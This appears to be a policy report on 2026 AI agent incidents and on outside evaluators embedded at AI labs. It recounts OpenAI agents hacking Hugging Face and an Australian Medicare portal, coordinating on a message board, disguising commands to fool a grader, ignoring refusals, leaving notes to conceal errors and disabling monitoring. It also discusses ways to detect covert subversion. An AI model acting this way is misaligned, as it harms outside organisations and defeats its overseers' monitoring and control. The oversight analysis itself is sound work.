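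METR had no established template, so it could follow the evidence, but the companies also had a lot of control over what readers saw. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. A fixed list of required disclosures carries little risk of box-ticking, because it would specify what the assessor gets to see without prescribing how to test it or what to conclude.

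## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

Within three months of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta also admitted that their models had entered systems without permission. These cases show how long it can take for people affected by an incident to learn about it, and where the delays arise.

The table gives the date of each step, or a question mark if the date is missing from the developers' statements and press reports described below. The dates for Google and Meta come from Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026), which covers each case in one sentence.

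| Incident | Event | Developer learned of its role | Victim heard | A government heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11–13 July | 20 July | Detected the attack itself; heard from OpenAI on 20 July | ? | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September, as the victim was a government agency | 23 September |
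| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | ? | ? | ? | ? | 30 July |
| A real website, in a test by the security firm Irregular (OpenAI's model) | ? | 29 July | By 4 August | ? | 4 August |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | ? | ? | ? | 18 September |
| A system entered during a test (Meta's Muse Spark 1.1) | ? | ? | ? | ? | By 29 September |
| Outside accounts and services, in a UK AISI test (OpenAI's model and another developer's) | 25–28 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | ? | 28 July, when UK AISI noticed | 4 August |

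Google's case has the longest known gap, with at least 110 days between the test and the company's public confirmation. The column for governments has very few dates, but developers may have told governments privately. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so OpenAI could have reported the Hugging Face breach to the state without the public finding out.

### The victim announced it first

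OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the problem began in May, when agents in training started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and also found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents scanning the research network during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

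A week later the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI tightened its controls, told Artifactory's maker, JFrog, about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed its hacking tests the next day. The company already had the information needed to stop the agents, but it hadn't reached the people who could use it. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

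The agents got onto the internet on 8 July and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. They eventually ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems started another investigation. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address during its investigation. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

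Once OpenAI made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. This was quick, but the attack had ended a week earlier. The case also prompted OpenAI to review its older training and test runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach.

Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that 15 states have since jointly demanded more transparency from the company. It says that OpenAI "released" the model in July, whereas OpenAI describes the main model involved as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. Officials can easily get such details wrong when they must piece an incident together from public statements, and whether a model was released affects which legal duties might apply.

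### An email to the Medicare agency

The Medicare breach took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. An OpenAI agent was looking up public medical spending as part of an internal test. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the server without a password, read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the Australian government is also investigating why its systems failed to detect the intrusion.

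Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, Australian time. It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, through an inbox meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and began dealing with the email on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

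About 39 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for about 30 of those days and the government for nine. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relies largely on the Guardian's reporting, adds that Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The government therefore also has delays to fix, although it could hardly have responded before it received the email.

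In its email, OpenAI had reported the problem much as a security researcher would report a weakness in somebody else's software. That method had worked with JFrog, which needed to repair its product. Services Australia also had a weakness to repair, but an intruder belonging to OpenAI had already used it. A telephone call to the government's cybersecurity agency would have made the urgency much clearer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. Altman didn't mention the breach, according to Mynavi News, and it's unclear whether he knew about it.

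ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The company had wanted to finish before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The later view is more convincing. Like a nuclear plant first calling its regulator, OpenAI could have reported early on only that an agent had entered the portal and that the company was still checking what the agent had read.

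The documents also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. The government then set up a taskforce to examine whether anyone had committed a crime and whether existing law was adequate for AI agents. Information Age reports that the breach has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

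### When the reporting period starts

Bot Mutiny counts 84 days between the breach and the email, but it dates the breach in universal time and the email in Australian time. In a single time zone, Services Australia went about 83 days without a warning. OpenAI couldn't have reported the breach before discovering it, and the email came about 30 days after that discovery.

The next table applies the American and European deadlines to the case, as if the breach qualified under each.

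| Rule | Due if the period ran from the breach | Due if it ran from 11 August | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 3 July | 26 August | Probably not |
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 21 June | 14 August | Probably not, and the duties start in 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 23 June | 16 August | Arguable |

If the reporting period ran from the breach, OpenAI would have missed every deadline before it knew there was anything to report. That rule would punish slow detection as well as slow reporting. It might push developers to read their logs sooner, but it would also give a company that found an old incident a reason not to report it, since the report would already be late.

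If the period ran from 11 August, the email of 10 September would have been 15 days late in California, unless OpenAI could show that it didn't "discover" the incident until it had validated the facts. That argument would be weaker in New York and Illinois, because OpenAI's security team had already written up the incident by then.

The argument would probably never arise, because the breach doesn't seem to meet the state definition. The agent ignored refusals and bypassed the controls that blocked it, which most people would call a loss of control. But the state laws count a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal information, so a link to a catastrophic risk would be hard to show. No public account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI either.

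The European Code comes closer because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when nobody is hurt. OpenAI could argue that a break-in at a statistics portal wasn't serious, and that the EU's rules may not reach a model used only inside the company. The incident happened in Australia, but even a prompt report would have gone to officials in California or Brussels, and no rule would have obliged them to warn the Australian government.

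### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face breach and set the limits of their work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood and took part as a contractor to METR.

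They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and began that evening. They were due to spend two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there, finishing on 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators got much more evidence from the extra visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, chosen by searching for any agent that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check for missing records, the investigators took 100 messages at random and looked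 for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to exploit didn't work. These agents looked for ways to cheat but believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and much less to steal answers.

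This finding is useful because it changes what OpenAI needs to fix. Hiding the answers more carefully would do little about agents that are trying to fool a grader. Removing impossible tasks might do more, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's report also discusses cheating and impossible tasks, so the outside account partly overlaps with it, but readers can now compare the two.

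The investigators couldn't read most of this material because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The model had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it lied to them. A great deal of evidence supports the finding that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but summaries of particular agents' goals warrant more caution.

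OpenAI's terms limited the investigation in other ways.

- OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. This left out the message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July.
- The investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. How training had produced the behaviour, and whether it formed part of a wider pattern, were also outside the agreed questions.
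- They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, or take data directly from OpenAI's systems. They had to ask for what they wanted.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some background on how the main model was trained and used. The investigators state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they say so.

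OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents gained control of the system that stored it, so the agents could have altered entries. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try to delete messages and fail.

Mother Jones dismisses the result as "not exactly a complete study" and quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. It is fair to call the study incomplete, but more days on site would have fixed only part of the problem, because OpenAI had already excluded the questions most embarrassing to it, such as why its safeguards failed. Wijk and colleagues also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. This affected some of their judgements about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

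METR had asked for more after the breach became public. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse their training data. A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* went further, asking for access like that of the NTSB, which can compel witnesses to testify, and for a law requiring such access if developers refuse. OpenAI voluntarily shared a lot of sensitive material, but a company with more damaging facts to disclose could have refused.

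The investigation also shows why reporting duties can be hard to apply at first. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised which command they were running. As far as the investigators could tell, this was aimed at the grader rather than at people. A regulator could still argue that the agents had deceived their developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. If they had also materially increased catastrophic risk, the breach would count as a critical safety incident in California. A 15-day reporting period starting on 20 July would have ended on 4 August, when the investigators had completed only their first visit. OpenAI could reasonably say that it hadn't yet discovered the behaviour that made the incident reportable.

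### When outside tests cause the incident

Some of the summer's incidents began during safety tests run by outside organizations. In August OpenAI (2026) described two such cases, one at UK AISI and one at Irregular, which runs hacking tests for AI developers.

In UK AISI's test, which started on 25 July, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve hidden text. UK AISI gave them live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It told them which networks they could attack and named some systems as off limits. It didn't explicitly tell them what they could do with the internet connection, and later identified this as a possible cause of what followed.

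UK AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and models from another developer for the rest. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that the other developer's agent had left exposed, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup didn't work. UK AISI's monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour and told OpenAI six days later.

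The agents at Irregular weren't supposed to have internet access and were told they had none, but a configuration mistake connected them. The invented target in one exercise had the same name as a real website, so the model attacked the real site and used credentials it found there. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. Misconfigured tests at Irregular also led to incidents involving Meta's and Anthropic's models, according to a headline in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Because few firms can do this work, one evaluator's mistake can affect several developers.

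OpenAI's own staff ran the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and the Medicare breach also came from an internal evaluation, so these incidents aren't a case against outside testing. But outside evaluators need some of the same controls as developers, especially when they remove a model's safeguards to see how dangerous it can be. Whether to provide internet access is a harder choice, because an isolated test is safer but may underestimate a model that would do better with tools from the internet.

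The rules began to change within weeks. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and its evaluators agree the scope of a test, approve internet access or weaker safeguards, handle credentials and decide when to stop. Irregular paused the affected tests and began writing guidance on containment. UK AISI worked on a more secure environment while its riskiest tests were paused. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym in its own research systems, removed Artifactory and initially cut off all outgoing network traffic.

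The state laws require developers, not evaluators, to report incidents. If an evaluator's test causes an incident, the developer may not know until the evaluator tells it. UK AISI took twice as long to tell OpenAI as New York will allow a developer to tell the state. OpenAI's review was also meant to set clearer rules for notifying it of incidents. A contract could require evaluators to report within a day, and to tell the affected organisation directly if they can identify it.

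### California goes to court

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it failed to secure and monitor its tests, misled the public about safety and created a public nuisance. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". The article doesn't explain how he counted them or how many involved systems outside OpenAI, so the figure is an allegation and, for now, weak evidence of how much harm occurred.

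OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, and said it had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with Bonta's office. Other developers' disclosures support his claim that other labs have found the same problem, but they don't rebut Bonta's allegation that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI's own report describes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July.

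The lawsuit relies on laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI missed a deadline under SB 53. That isn't surprising, because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the total would be only $200,000. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the challenged conduct, which could cost it far more.

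Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, he cites its October disclosure that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. OpenAI's lawyers may now advise it to publish less, because a voluntary blog post has none of the legal protection that CIRCIA, the federal cyberattack reporting law, gives companies' reports.

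Bonta argues that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company hasn't been open about them. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records, including those from the weeks in May and June that METR and Redwood had no chance to examine.

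## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, July to December 2026

METR and Redwood went into OpenAI to study the Hugging Face breach after the attack was over. Apollo Research wanted evaluators to start much earlier, while a model is still in training, in what it calls a training-run assessment. Evaluators would study post-training, the stage in which a developer uses example answers and rewards to shape how a model behaves. They would examine checkpoints from this stage, the tasks the model practised on, its attempts at them, the rewards it received and how the company's staff responded to warning signs.

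Suppose a model halfway through training begins to write in its reasoning that it should hide its mistakes. Staff penalise such remarks, and the remarks disappear. The model may have stopped hiding mistakes, or it may only have stopped writing about it, and testers who see only the finished model may be unable to tell which. Evaluators with checkpoints from before and after the penalty could give both the same difficult tasks and count how many mistakes each hid.

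OpenAI reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to conceal errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The case shows that important evidence can turn up during training, but it doesn't prove that developers need outsiders to find such behaviour, because OpenAI published it itself.

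Evaluators can also use training records to find out why a model did well on a test. Some evaluators test whether a model resists attempts to shut it down. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that John Steidley, chief of staff at the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, thinks outsiders need the training data and logs to tell whether a developer trained its model to do well on that particular test.

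It is doubtful that evaluators stationed inside OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, though many researchers, including some at Apollo, think they could have. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' notes in May and the alert in June, but the tests continued. An evaluator without the power to stop a test would have had to persuade the same people, though someone whose only job was to look for such signs might have pressed harder.

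### A three-week pilot at OpenAI

On 21 July, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the breach, METR and Redwood began a separate pilot at the company. Each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitors its own agents. The pilot lasted until 11 August, overlapping with the Hugging Face investigation.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on the premises and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has checked the fixes.

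OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood had also given up the right to say on their own whether OpenAI had removed anything. The terms of the Hugging Face investigation were better in this respect because they let the investigators tell readers whether a redaction affected their conclusions. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

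### The September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that developers should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. As a first step, he wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether a company kept its safety commitments and whether its models behaved as intended. The same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in opening up to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

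Neither pledge settled what "employee-like" meant. Employees of a large AI company don't all see the same things, and some probably know little about how it trains its newest model.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR and Transluce. The letter sets five conditions.

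- Evaluators are independent and have the final say over what they write. No developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes a payment depend on what they find.
- Each developer brings in several organisations with different expertise, which are free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and must do so within a time limit.
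- The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators over unflattering findings, for example by suing them. Their funding is secure enough to survive such a finding.
- Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk candidly to relevant staff one to one.

These conditions would give some of the signatories' organisations more work and influence. The last condition is still useful because it lets someone check whether evaluators have "employee-like access" by comparing what they can open with what the company's own risk assessors can open. But the conditions protect only the evaluators from retaliation, not the employees who speak to them, and this gap began to matter within weeks.

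On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Its evaluators will have access "comparable to an employee's", so they can watch training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can use other evaluators.

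Anthropic pays Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. In December 2025, the two companies had already agreed to promote Claude to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. This is the sort of commercial tie the letter's signatories wanted to rule out. Accenture can probably supply trained people faster than any nonprofit, but publishing a harsh report would put its other business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation contract.

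### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts that Korbak and Wang published on 8 October. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR. It gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

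Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies sharing any. Wang warned OpenAI's remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects the company's statements in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that nobody lost their job for raising safety concerns. It later cited a "significant breach of trust" but didn't publicly explain what the breach was.

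Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone whose job is to brief METR could share a document that OpenAI thought METR shouldn't have. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but those wouldn't stop it from telling the employees what they had done, and Korbak says it didn't.

The three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, asking the company to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models' reasoning, and let its researchers keep talking openly with outsiders. They also wanted written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and clear rules would be better evidence that it agreed.

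Evaluators had a direct interest in the dispute because they learn much of what they know about a company from talking with its employees. An OpenAI engineer who sees a problem might now keep it from an evaluator, and California's special whistleblower rules don't seem to cover what employees tell evaluators.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees would work inside the company. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, it gave them work computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

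METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is a change from METR's review of Anthropic's risk report that same month, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

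METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier, because if one in the lowest tier publishes nothing, it could have found nothing or Anthropic could have blocked publication.

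Anthropic compares the top tier to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike a bank, Anthropic has no legal duty to let METR stay.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord of September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four good choices but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, in which he had promised more.

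Apollo has the most detailed plan. Six of its staff will spend four months looking for "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions, for instance by weakening the controls on itself or later models. Apollo will test four claims.

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion. A record of training tasks in which the model earned more reward by deceiving its supervisors would count against this.
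2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it. Evaluators can refute this with one clear success, but if they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Apollo would need logs of that use, and a clean result means little if the logs have gaps.
4. If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would give it away. This fails if the model can plan without writing anything down, or if the monitors overlook what it writes.

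The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, investigators may mistake an attempt at subversion in the logs for an honest error. Finding no attempts would then give Apollo little reason to believe there were none.

Testing separate claims lets readers see which ones Apollo could assess and which it couldn't. Apollo plans one report on the incentives in training and another on the other three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't answer. But anything outside the four claims gets little attention. For example, Apollo won't assess whether OpenAI's managers respond properly to alerts, and their failure to do so was a large part of what went wrong before the Hugging Face breach.

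METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning is the part of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

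Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of models during training and help OpenAI's researchers correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and he is probably right. The work may make the models safer, but it is different from checking OpenAI's claims for the public.

### The terms compared

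The first table compares what the evaluators can see and whom they can talk to. In both tables, a question mark means that the term does not appear in the announcements and press reports described here.

| Arrangement | People and duration | Models and records | Contact with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | One person each; three weeks | Internal code and documents | Some technical staff |
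| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | Six people; duration ? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Anthropic encourages staff to treat them as colleagues |
| Anthropic's two lower tiers | ? | More in the middle tier than in the lowest | ? |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Number of people ?; investment planned over five years | "Comparable to an employee's" | Can speak directly to employees |
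| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models and checkpoints; relevant code, training data, reasoning text, rewards and monitoring records | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names |
| METR at OpenAI, November | ? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | Probably pre-approved employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | ? | Approved models and safety documents | Pre-approved researchers |
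| Goodfire at OpenAI | ? | "Deep access" to models and systems, including training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers |

The second compares money and publication.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the developer can redact | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? | Other business ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | METR takes no payment; Redwood ? | Sensitive information | No | METR gets free use of models |
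| METR at Anthropic (top tier) | METR | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Yes, and say whether they were justified | METR gets free use of models |
| Anthropic's two lower tiers | ? | Lowest tier needs permission to publish; middle tier doesn't | ? | ? |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | ? | ? | Joint business promoting Claude |
| Apollo at OpenAI | ? | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, and explain how they affect the conclusions | Earlier joint research |
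| METR at OpenAI, November | METR takes no payment | ? | ? | METR gets free use of models |
| Transluce at OpenAI | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | ? | ? | ? | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion |

Although METR takes no payment, critics such as David Sacks question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

On paper, METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the conditions in the September letter. But METR is one organisation, and the signatories also wanted several with different expertise. OpenAI chose four, which comes closer to meeting that request. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but likewise cautioned that a handful of organisations shouldn't control oversight.

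Evaluators at OpenAI have less access to staff and internal discussions. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an NPR report, describes a list of employees with whom evaluators may have substantive conversations. They can ask to talk to someone else, but must involve OpenAI's management first. They also have no access to Slack, where employees discuss their work informally. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale criticised both limits. An evaluator who could read Slack might learn that engineers distrust a monitor months before anyone wrote it in a formal document.

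Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of an evaluator's team. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't a neutral observer, but most of the terms it describes come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

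### Publishing what employees say

Before Apollo can publish something it hears from OpenAI's employees, it must either verify it independently or get a formal attestation, in which OpenAI confirms the statement as a company.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records and report it if found, subject to OpenAI's right to redact confidential information. If the records were missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said. If OpenAI refused, Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's claim, but it could tell readers that the company had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

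There are sensible reasons for such a rule. An employee may be repeating a rumour or may know only part of the story, and a company can reasonably object to having an offhand remark published in a report. Attestation also makes the company responsible for the answer, so it would be harder for the company to blame a false one on an engineer's confusion. Financial auditors similarly ask managers to confirm their statements in a signed letter, and normally cannot give a clean opinion if the managers refuse.

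The rule has a drawback for employees, though. When Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what an employee told Apollo and may be able to work out which employee it was. OpenAI also has a record of formal conversations, because Apollo's terms require one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). An employee on the approved list who follows the rules is safer than Korbak was, because it is harder to claim that the conversation was unauthorised. But employees who remember the October dismissals may tell Apollo only what they are happy for their managers to read.

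### What six people can do in four months

Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, or six for each of Apollo's four claims if Apollo divides the time equally. Apollo has to use some of that time to learn OpenAI's systems, build tests and write the two reports.

The team's six people, each working 160 hours a month, have 3,840 hours over four months. One million tokens of text is about 750,000 words, which would take someone 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so the team could get through about 77 transcripts of that length if it did nothing else. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had about 1,300 transcripts from that one incident, many of them at least that long. Apollo will have to rely on small samples or let AI models do most of the reading, with the kinds of mistakes that METR and Redwood ran into.

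In the July pilot, a small team found several serious faults with less than one and a half person-months of work. But a team needs far more time to conclude that a fault doesn't exist anywhere in a company, and three of Apollo's four claims are conclusions of that kind.

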